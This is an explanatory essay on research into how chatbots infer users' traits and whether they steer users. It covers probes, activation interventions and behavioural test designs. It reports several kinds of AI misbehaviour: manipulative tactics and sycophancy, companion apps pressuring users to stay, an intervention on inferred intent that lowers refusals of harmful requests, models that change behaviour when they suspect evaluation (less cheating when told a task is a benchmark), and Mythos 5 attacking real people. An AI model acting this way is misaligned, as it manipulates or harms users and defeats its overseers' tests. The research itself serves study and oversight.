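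*What gives you away*, an online post about such probes, describes a neutral message that scored about 2.75, which corresponds to a 94% probability that the user is male. The phrase "dad of three" raised the score to 5.5, or 99.6%, while "mum of three" lowered it to 0, or 50%. The two phrases moved the score equally far in opposite directions, and the 50% result seems odd because the neutral message already scored as strongly male.

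Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes in TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it. They studied the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat. Because real conversations with known user traits are scarce, they generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic status. The probes identified these traits correctly in 94% to 98% of test conversations, depending on the trait.

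### Changing the user model

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the user, but the model may not be using it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations, a method called activation intervention. The probe's weights define a direction v, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's score. At one or more layers, the researchers replace the activation vector h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. The user's message stays the same, so any systematic difference in the reply must come from the change. Careful researchers also test random directions, because a large enough change of any kind will alter the reply somehow.

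In 2025, *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues in the TalkTuner group, applied this method to several open models. The study used causal mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. The researchers first used probes to measure how a user's traits affected the activations. Then they changed the activations along the probes' directions and had the models answer 120 requests. The replies changed in the same way as when the researchers put the information about the user directly into the prompt. When they gradually raised the user's represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

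This is good evidence that traits can affect replies through the user model. It is weaker evidence about how much ordinary tailoring works this way, since an artificial change may be larger than any a real conversation produces.

### Inferences from hobbies, names and jobs

In the TalkTuner conversations, the models playing the users often conveyed a trait through stereotypes, so it was hard to tell whether the probes had detected the trait or the stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated the two by using templates for the users' messages. Each simulated user either stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start or revealed nothing, then asked for six rounds of advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The study covered 13 demographic groups and three open models of seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma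 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2). The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone, with an extra category for users who had disclosed nothing.

All three models inferred traits from stereotypes. When users who hadn't revealed their race mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Llama's writing suggests that the probe had detected an assumption about the user and not just a topic such as miso soup. After one such conversation, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop. When users asked directly about their race or another trait, however, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers.

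Stating an identity reduced these inferences but did not always prevent them. Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations in which users had stated theirs. When users told Gemma they were white but mentioned interests associated with another race, its probe predicted the stereotyped race more often than the stated one. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected such errors by shifting the activations towards the stated group. But for users who had not stated an identity, shifting the activations towards "no information" generally failed, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

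In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found similar inferences in four open models with up to 24 billion parameters. They trained probes on conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class. The conversations also mentioned other people, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to read only the user's traits. They then applied the probes to conversations in which users mentioned only a job. In the three larger models, the gender readings closely followed the share of women in that job in the United States (rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87). For OLMo, whose training data is public, the readings also followed the gender associations of jobs in the training text, which suggests that such inferences come from pre-training.

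Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested career advice, which is what Mara wanted. GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when its notes about the user mentioned sports associated with men, it chose stereotypically male occupations in 82.7% of cases, compared with 62.5% for sports associated with women. They could not inspect GPT-5's activations, so this result describes only its behaviour.

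A model acts on what it has inferred about a user, which may be wrong, so the user's real gender is not always the right standard for judging a probe. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce therefore measure a model's "revealed belief". They add a question whose answer depends on the trait, such as where to renew a driver's licence, and another language model judges what the answer assumes about the user. Instead of a simple probe, they use a decoder, a copy of the model that they trained to receive activations and answer questions about the user in English.

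On real conversations with the smaller Llama 3.1 model, the decoder identified users' gender with 61% accuracy, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It agreed with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender, which suggests that the decoder was reading what the model had inferred. These figures are modest, though, and the researchers kept only conversations in which two different questions revealed the same belief. For the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, the decoder's accuracy was 47%. Asking that model directly was much less accurate, partly because models tend to avoid discussing gender.

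### Perceived intent and refusals

A model's inferences about a user can also affect whether it answers. *Who's asking?* (2024) reports that whether a safety-trained model discloses harmful content depends significantly on who it takes the user to be. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that models represent users' knowledge, intent, emotion and belief in small subspaces, each with several directions, rather than along a single direction for "the user". The position of the activations along some of these directions predicted whether the model would refuse a prompt.

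Prediction alone is weak evidence here, because a request for instructions to make a weapon both suggests bad intentions and gives the model a reason to refuse. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the request fixed. They used two copies of the same model and let only one read a conversation. They trained a small component to compress the first copy's activations into 128 numbers, transform these, and add the result to the second copy's activations. They adjusted the component until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first to multiple-choice questions about the user.

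This produced a much more effective way of changing the user model. In Llama 3.1, changes based on the compressed information switched the model's answer about the targeted trait in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for changes based on the ordinary activations and 13% for random ones. Holmov and colleagues then gave Llama harmful requests and moved the user's inferred intent from hostile towards benign. Its refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing the user's inferred gender.

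### Emotion, trust and wanting approval

Gender and income matter less to Mara's complaint than her mood, her trust in the chatbot and what she seemed to want from it. There is less research on the last three.

Emotional language has a large effect on activations. In *TEMPER* (2026), researchers rewrote 900 quantitative problems in emotional language and compared the activations of four open models. The emotional versions shifted activations three to four times as far as versions with the emotion removed again, and plain paraphrases shifted them even less. A probe could identify the emotional versions almost perfectly. But these results concern the emotion in a text, which may not be the same as an inference about the person who wrote it.

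Holmov and colleagues address the question more directly. Their 13 attributes include the user's apparent emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user is looking for truth, confirmation or persuasion. In all three models they studied, the direction from sceptical to trusting was almost the same as the direction from hostile to benign intent. Tolerance of AI errors and style of interaction also lay along this direction. So a change meant to make a model treat someone as trusting would also make it treat them as well-meaning. Models of this size may therefore have no separate representation of the kind of trust that makes a person easy to mislead, although the questions used to find the directions may have been too coarse to reveal one.

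*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for Mara. The researchers asked language models to describe the people who had written a set of messages, including requests for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions of people asking about relationships and personal conflicts. The researchers also had models rate each user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as how much the user was seeking validation, emotional support or information. They then trained probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models.

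When Cheng and colleagues changed the activations so that Llama treated users as wanting more validation, support or company, its replies became more validating and less direct. Changes in the opposite direction reduced this kind of sycophancy with little loss of quality. Changing the activations had much less effect on factual errors. Unexpectedly, the model hedged more when they made it treat users as wanting objectivity. The researchers use "assumption" as shorthand and do not claim that models have beliefs.

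They also gave three models eight real transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during conversations with chatbots. Each transcript had more than 500 exchanges. GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings of how much support and validation the users wanted rose as the conversations went on, while Llama's fell. These ratings show how models interpret such a conversation when asked about it, but not what happened inside the chatbot that took part. The users may also really have wanted more support as time went on.

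Models may also misjudge what people want from them. Cheng and colleagues showed participants statements that sounded like requests for reassurance. Participants expected reassurance or sympathy to be the main aim in 94% of cases when they imagined the statements as messages to another person, but in 58% when they imagined them as messages to an AI. The researchers suggest that models learn from conversations between people and do not adjust for this difference. If so, Mara's chatbot could have treated her messages as requests for encouragement when she wanted to know whether the plan was sound.

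### Technical limits

Evidence from interventions and from GPT-5's career advice makes it fairly safe to conclude that language models infer traits users have not disclosed, and that these inferences shape their replies. High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well a classifier could guess the traits of TalkTuner's users without examining the model. The classifier, which counted words and short word sequences, was right 92% to 98% of the time, about as often as the probes. The models that played the users had written conversations that revealed the traits. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model represents the traits.

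Garg's remedy is to measure how much of the possible improvement over such a baseline a probe achieves:

(probe accuracy − baseline) / (highest possible accuracy − baseline).

Some probes do well by this standard. Researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, using statements that compare numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes were right 97% of the time and the word counter 49%, so the probes achieved 94% of the possible improvement over the word counter.

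Evidence is mixed on whether probes for user traits transfer this well. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, probes trained on synthetic conversations identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy, though a classifier that only counts words might also do well on those comments. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on users' explicit statements of their traits classified other such statements almost perfectly, but did poorly at predicting what a model had inferred from ordinary conversations. For Llama, the probes' score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect. This casts some doubt on studies that trained probes on explicit introductions, including those of Neplenbroek and colleagues and of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti.

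A probe can also find only what researchers have labeled. Chen and colleagues removed the category "non-binary" from their data because the synthetic conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The wording of a question can similarly limit what researchers find. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces inferences about users to individual neurons, but it does so by making the model fill in a biographical summary of the user, which the researchers call a relatively contrived setting.

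Most of this work used small open models, since outsiders cannot inspect the activations of commercial ones. Anthropic's researchers, who can inspect their own company's models, report in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal, that they trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Descriptions of activations in Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller Claude models mentioned traits of the user such as gender, though the training did not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. Behavioural evidence also suggests that models represent who they are talking to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026) that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher.

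Information can also be present in the activations without affecting replies. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder on a single middle layer, and it identified users' traits about as well as one trained on all layers. But when they altered the activations until the single-layer decoder's output changed to a different trait, the model's behaviour changed much less than when they did the same with the all-layer decoder. Even successful interventions are imprecise. When Holmov and colleagues changed Llama's representation of one user trait, 37% of its answers about other traits changed too.

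### Why good advice also needs a user model

A good teacher notices which steps a pupil finds difficult and chooses the next exercise accordingly, but a con artist also watches people closely. Finding a user model in a chatbot therefore does not show which of them the chatbot resembles. The same system can use the same information for either purpose. For example, Jiang and colleagues studied models that had a customer's money troubles to consider, both with and without a sales target.

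Suppose investigators examined Mara's chatbot and found a direction in its activations that represented "this user wants approval". Suppose the activations moved along that direction during the second week, and moving them back made the replies cooler and restored the warning about the written agreement. This would show that the chatbot left out the warning partly because of what it had inferred about her, but it would still fit all three histories. Text written for someone who wants approval tends to be approving, so a model that only continued the conversation would behave this way. So would a model that had learned a habit of praising people who want praise, or one that used praise to keep her writing. The chatbot was matching her apparent wishes in the first two cases and steering her in the third.

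Failing to find a user model would not rule out targeted steering either. Such steering requires some information about the user, but that information may be very crude. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage the harmful wishes of users who liked red. It could have linked the colour to encouragement without representing anyone as gullible. A probe for gullibility might therefore find nothing, even though the model treated the easily influenced users differently.

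Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate rather than exploitative if a fully informed user would endorse it. This is a sensible test of whether tailoring is good for the user, but it does not identify the cause, because matching and steering can each pass or fail it.

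## Which behavioural tests can tell steering from matching?

An investigator who cannot see inside a chatbot can still look for the difference between matching and steering by running many conversations and changing one thing at a time.

### What each predicts

Suppose many people in Mara's position consult her chatbot, half of them leaning towards leaving their jobs and half towards staying. A matching chatbot would encourage each person's existing leaning. A chatbot that steers people towards investing would end up giving both halves the same recommendation, perhaps after agreeing with each at first. But a financial adviser who tells every client to pay off credit card debt first is not manipulating anyone, and a chatbot may just have a general tendency to recommend new businesses. Identical recommendations are stronger evidence of steering when the options are equally good for the users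 and the system gains from only one of them.

A chatbot that is steering a user should also change its argument when one fails. If Mara said that she no longer cared about being her own boss, a chatbot steering her towards the investment would try another argument, such as how much her friend needed her. A matching chatbot would become less enthusiastic as she did. One new argument is weak evidence of steering, since helpful advisers also answer objections. A series of arguments that share only their conclusion is harder to explain as matching.

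If a system is steering a user to gain a payoff, it should stop when the payoff is removed. Ward and colleagues' test removes the payoff by guaranteeing an outcome, but this can also change what advice the user needs. An investigator can avoid this problem by removing a payoff that makes no difference to the user, such as a commission the user never knew about. Behaviour aimed at earning the commission would then stop, while behaviour that came from habit or responded to the user's mood would continue.

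Steering may concentrate on the users it works on, but it need not if the system isn't penalised for pushing everyone. Finding such a concentration would not rule out matching, because people who are easily influenced may also ask for more reassurance. The best comparison is between users who write the same things but respond differently to steering. Williams and colleagues came close to this with two groups of simulated users distinguished only by a favourite colour.

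### Crossing the user's leaning with the system's payoff

An experiment can vary the user's leaning and the company's payoff independently. For example, a chatbot might advise people on two savings accounts, A and B, which are equally good for them. Half the users lean towards A and half towards B. For each conversation, the researchers toss a coin to decide which account earns the company a commission, and they tell the chatbot but not the user. The table shows how often two invented systems recommend A.

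| User leans towards | Account that pays | Pure matching | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80% | 90% |
| B | A | 20% | 60% |
| A | B | 80% | 40% |
| B | B | 20% | 10% |

For the matching system, the user's leaning changes the rate by 60 points and the payoff has no effect. For the mixed system, switching the payoff from B to A raises the rate by 50 points, from 40% to 90% among users who lean towards A and from 10% to 60% among the rest. The user's leaning changes the rate by 30 points whichever account pays. The experiment therefore measures how much the mixed system responds to the payoff and how much to the user's leaning.

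If Mara's chatbot stood to gain from her investment, her transcript belongs in the first row, because she already leaned towards the option that benefited it. A recommendation of A in that row has a probability of 80% under matching and 90% in the mixed system, so it favours the mixed system by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125. Ten separate conversations like this, each ending in a recommendation of A, would favour it by a factor of about 3.2. A single recommendation of A to a user who leaned towards B, when A benefited the chatbot, would favour it almost as strongly, by a factor of 60/20, or 3. An investigator would therefore learn more from a few users whose wishes conflicted with the company's interests than from many complaints like Mara's.

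The experiment can be small. With 100 conversations in each row, the standard error of the mixed system's payoff effect is about 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce an effect of 50 points.

Telling the chatbot that A pays a commission also draws attention to A, which could itself explain the effect, since a model may favour whatever its instructions mention. The researchers therefore need a control that mentions A without attaching any benefit to it. Alternatively, they could train two copies of the model, rewarding one for sales of A and the other for sales of B. A difference between the copies would show what the reward had selected, but each copy might recommend its account out of habit and keep doing so after the commission ended.

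A chatbot could also show a large payoff effect by giving every user the same sales pitch. That is not tailoring, so it is not steering in the sense used here. To tell the difference, the researchers would have to record the chatbot's arguments as well as its recommendations. Suppose it praised A's safety to anxious users and A's returns to ambitious ones when A paid, and made the same arguments for B when B paid. That would suggest steering, because the arguments would depend on the user while the recommendation depended on the payoff.

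The researchers should also compare groups of users. If the payoff effect were 70 points among lonely users and 30 among an equal number of others, the average would still be 50.

### When approval is the payoff

A commission can reward a system for going against what the user wants, but approval usually cannot. If the payoff is a thumbs-up, and users give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, a matching system and an approval-seeking system will both agree with Mara. The two rows of the table in which leaning and payoff conflict are then empty, and ordinary conversations will seldom provide examples for them. This is the hardest case, and it is realistic because developers do train chatbots on ratings.

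Researchers can distinguish matching from approval-seeking by testing users who favour A but give higher ratings to replies that argue for B. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 80% of users who reward agreement. If it is matching people's opinions, it should also agree with about 80% of the users who reward disagreement, but if it is seeking approval, that figure should fall as it learns what they like. The test would fail if users said they liked being challenged, because following that wish is also matching. Even without such statements, ratings reveal something about what a user wants, so a cleaner test would take them from a third person who reads the conversation and prefers disagreement, while the user keeps asking for support.

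Another test is to remove the ratings and tell the chatbot so. If it becomes less agreeable, it was probably agreeing at least partly for the sake of the rating. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous. The chatbot may have been matching all along, or it may have kept a habit that ratings produced in training. It may also be responding to Mara's thanks, a kind of approval that the test doesn't remove.

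A chatbot can also sometimes get more approval over a whole conversation by disagreeing at first. Suppose users rate each of five replies from 0 to 1, and the chatbot has seen enough earlier conversations to learn how they do so. Agreeing throughout gets 0.6 per reply, or 3.0 in total. Disagreeing in the first reply gets only 0.2, but users who have heard an honest objection trust the chatbot more and rate each of the next four replies 0.8, for a total of 3.4. A system that pursues approval over the whole conversation will therefore start with an objection, which a matching system will not do.

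An honest adviser might object too, so the researchers need a second version in which the later ratings stay at 0.6 and an early objection lowers the total to 2.6. The honest adviser objects in both versions, while the approval-seeker objects only when doing so raises its total rating. But an approval-seeker that considers only the next rating agrees in both versions, as a matching system does. Training on single thumbs-up clicks would probably favour this short-sighted approval-seeking, and only the tests with contrarian users or missing ratings could distinguish it from matching.

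### Experiments that supply the aim

In the largest experiments with human participants, researchers gave the model an aim and studied what followed, rather than trying to discover whether a model has one.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their opinion of a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could back it with part of their bonus pay.

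In both groups that talked to Gemini, the instructions gave the model its goal. They also directed it to use manipulative tactics in one group, and prohibited it from inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone in the other. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions included manipulative tactics, and in 8.8% when they did not.

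The second figure suggests that a goal can lead a model to manipulate without being asked to, as Jiang and colleagues found with sales targets. But no group discussed the policies with a Gemini that had no side to argue for, so we cannot tell how much of the 8.8% came from the goal and how much from the way the model usually talks about politics.

Gemini did not reliably influence people more when it used more tactics. In the policy studies, both versions of Gemini influenced people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In the finance studies, where Gemini had the most effect, the manipulative instructions strengthened existing leanings more often than the goal alone did, but were no better at reversing them. In the health studies, where Gemini had the least effect, only the manipulative instructions reversed more opinions than the cards did. Appeals to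 fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and maligning other people with more. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory. Gemini may, for instance, have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

Participants' leanings agreed with the model's goal in some conversations and opposed it in others, as in the savings experiment. But the study measured how people's opinions changed and did not report whether Gemini chose different arguments for different people.

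*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) included the comparison that the DeepMind study lacked. In the PUPPET study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Across six conditions, the model had no hidden incentive, a benevolent one, or a harmful one, such as making the user more dependent on AI. In half of the conditions, it also had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

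The model was again instructed to pursue an aim. In the conditions with a hidden incentive, it was also prompted to use manipulative tactics, so the design does not separate the effect of having an aim from the effect of the tactics.

The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to the conversations. The tactics these methods detected did not correlate with how far participants' beliefs had moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. But the comparison with the detection methods treated a participant who moved ten points away from the model's goal the same as one who moved ten points towards it, which could have hidden a real relationship.

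Both studies nevertheless give a reason not to judge influence by counting tactics. A model may use guilt and urgency throughout a conversation without influencing the user. Tactics are also poor evidence of an aim, since a model can steer with sound arguments, and it can write guilt-inducing sentences because its training data contained many of them.

Concealment seems to matter more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model that they had instructed to pursue a harmful hidden objective. Participants who saw an on-screen description of the model's tactics and the incentives behind them moved 78% less towards the objective than those who didn't. To give users of a real product the same information, somebody would first have to find out the hidden incentive.

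### Replies to people who say goodbye

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot wants to leave, but a company that earns money from advertisements and subscriptions would like them to stay. Farewells are therefore a case where the user's leaning conflicts with the company's payoff, and they occur every day in real products.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer artificial friends or partners. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded 200 replies from each app. They classed 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as emotionally manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellness, gave no manipulative replies. Some of the manipulative replies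 complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted that there was more to tell. Others described physically holding the user back.

These answers keep people talking. In a second study, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a plain goodbye in reply sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five tactics in the experiment prolonged the chat by provoking curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers examined, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

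A system that matched the user's stated wish would have said goodbye, so the manipulative answers are evidence against that kind of matching. They don't show what the apps were doing instead, and the source of any aim is unknown. De Freitas and colleagues infer the source from the companies' business incentives and from the contrast with Flourish, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in purpose and style. A company might have written the tactics into the model's instructions, or trained the model on a measure such as session length. The model might also have learned the tactics from fiction. Several of the apps let people talk to invented characters, and characters in romances often beg each other to stay.

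The payoff test would help here. With the company's cooperation, an investigator could run the same characters in a version of the app where longer chats earned nothing. Without it, the investigator could check how the characters behave at emotional moments that have little effect on the chat's length, such as a user's return from a holiday. If a character is just as needy then, neediness is probably part of its role. If it is needy only at farewells, and in a different way each time the user repeats the goodbye, that would look much more like steering.

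### Anecdotes, controls and words for minds

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers have been too quick to see plans in the behaviour of AI systems. They criticise research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people would not approve of, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

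Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and seemed to have invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without knowing it. The horse Clever Hans had similarly seemed to do arithmetic by picking up cues from his trainer. Terrace also proposed a simpler explanation than grammar, that chimpanzees made signs more or less at random until they got food. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" asking for an orange fits this explanation well.

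Matching and habit are more mundane explanations than steering. By these standards, the scratchpad in which a model wrote that it needed to keep Pedro "coming back to therapy" and the single conversation in which GPT-4 tried to elicit the word "banana" are both anecdotes. A tester who writes in the voice of a gullible person may also be cueing the model, as Clever Hans's questioners cued the horse, to produce the sort of reply that gullible people get in stories.

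Summerfield and colleagues also distinguish capability, what a system can do when told to, from propensity, what it tends to do otherwise. In one experiment they discuss, the model had instructions to achieve its goal at all costs. The DeepMind study uses "propensity" for how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, but the researchers had supplied the goal. Their figures measure how often Gemini used these tactics to pursue a goal it was given, not whether it would adopt such a goal by itself.

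This critique has reasonable replies. An anecdote can establish that something is possible, and a developer who learns that a chatbot recommended methamphetamine to a recovering addict should not wait to find out how often this happens before acting. Summerfield and colleagues accept that releasing preliminary findings early can be useful, and they do not dismiss the idea that AI systems scheme. Their complaint about missing controls is fair for many demonstrations but less fair for some of the research on users. Williams and colleagues compared gameable users with others, and Jiang and colleagues ran their models with and without a business objective.

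The objection to mentalistic language is fair when a speaker uses "wanted" only to redescribe a transcript, but much less fair when the speaker uses it to make predictions that an experiment could disprove.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent language models pick up signs that they are in an experiment, much as the horse Clever Hans picked up cues that nobody had intended to give. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

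A chatbot that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, but if it does, an experiment could miss a large effect. Suppose the mixed savings chatbot suspected a test in 96% of conversations and showed its 50-point payoff effect only in the other 4%. The measured effect would be 0.04 × 50, or 2 points. That is half the standard error of the experiment described above, so the researchers would probably conclude that the payoff made no difference.

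The evidence on how models' behaviour changes when they suspect a test is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. The models did worse in the tests, although one would expect them to do better if they were on their best behaviour there. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.

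On this evidence, what a model infers about a test's purpose matters more than whether it infers that it is being tested. A chatbot that infers researchers are measuring honesty may become blunter, and one that infers they are measuring salesmanship may push the account that carries the payoff. A wrong inference could therefore create or hide a payoff effect.

Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In a forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an experiment described there as very tentative. It added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Developers' own reports do not settle the matter. In *Anthropic should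 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but said little about which way the choices went.

Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions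 a simulation. The same should apply to a chatbot that exploits a lonely user while saying that the user is probably fictional.

Real conversations reduce the problem. If a company changes which account pays a commission, and its chatbot's advice to similar customers changes on the same day, there is no staged test for the model to detect. A company could also switch ratings off for randomly selected users. Outsiders need the company's help to do either, but they can send messages from invented users to a live product, as De Freitas and colleagues did with the companion apps, provided that the messages are convincing enough.

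## Can a model's internal workings reveal an aim for the user?

A company that suspects its chatbot of steering people can examine the model's activations as well as its conversations. To show that Mara's chatbot had an aim for her, investigators would have to establish four things:

1. The model represented Mara, for example as someone who wanted approval.
2. It represented how she would react to a possible reply, such as by taking offence at a warning.
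3. That prediction helped to select the reply.
4. The selection favoured some outcome, such as a longer conversation, whether or not Mara had good reason to want it.

A model that represents Mara but predicts nothing about her can still match her mood. A model that uses predictions about her may resemble a considerate adviser who words bad news carefully because he expects it to upset her. The adviser differs from a con artist because his choice of words depends on her reasons.

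There is good evidence that several models represent their users. For the other steps in the chain, researchers have mostly studied related things instead, such as the words a model is about to write or the score it predicts it will receive.

### Planning ahead in verse

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrived at particular answers. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It consists of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or a rhyme. For each prompt, they graphed how the active features influenced one another and the next word. Because the substitute is imperfect, they checked the graphs by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

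Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

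So a system that writes one token at a time can look ahead and choose words for what they lead to, which removes one reason for thinking it cannot have aims. But this plan ended in a word of the model's own text, whereas a plan to steer Mara would have to end in something she thought or did.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

In another experiment, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it cannot do unaided. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's written working also changed and led to the new answer. On an easier problem with a square root, the model calculated correctly whatever answer the user suggested.

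The cosine answer is best described as matching, because it followed whatever the user suggested. The model worked toward a goal that the user had supplied. Mara's chatbot could have argued for the investment in the same way, by starting from the conclusion she favoured and finding reasons for it.

However, the model may have argued backwards from the user's suggested answer in order to win approval, as a yes-man might. The graphs cannot rule this out, because they do not show why the model attended to that answer. The method does not trace what directs attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text.

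Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied attention in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used factual questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. By copying activations from one run into another, they found that in Llama 3.1 information about the opinion reached the last position of the prompt around layer 12, but the answer was settled only from layer 17. A few attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carried this information. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy. In the other two models, the information was spread over more heads.

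Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four were the same, and several of the others seemed to suppress the correct answer. Mara's enthusiasm and her objection to the warning may therefore have affected the replies through different mechanisms.

This also looks like matching, since the opinion biased the answer and the model showed no visible step of predicting the user's reaction. But the researchers were not looking for such a step, and a model has little reason to predict a reaction when it answers a factual question.

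### Internal directions for sycophancy

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait, then prompt it to behave differently, and subtract one set of average activations from the other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers automated this procedure in 2025 and used it to monitor and change sycophancy.

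Vennemeyer and colleagues doubted that sycophancy has a single direction. They computed separate directions for agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise. They used only questions the model could answer correctly by itself. In the early layers, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction was separate throughout, and changing one of the three behaviours had little effect on the others.

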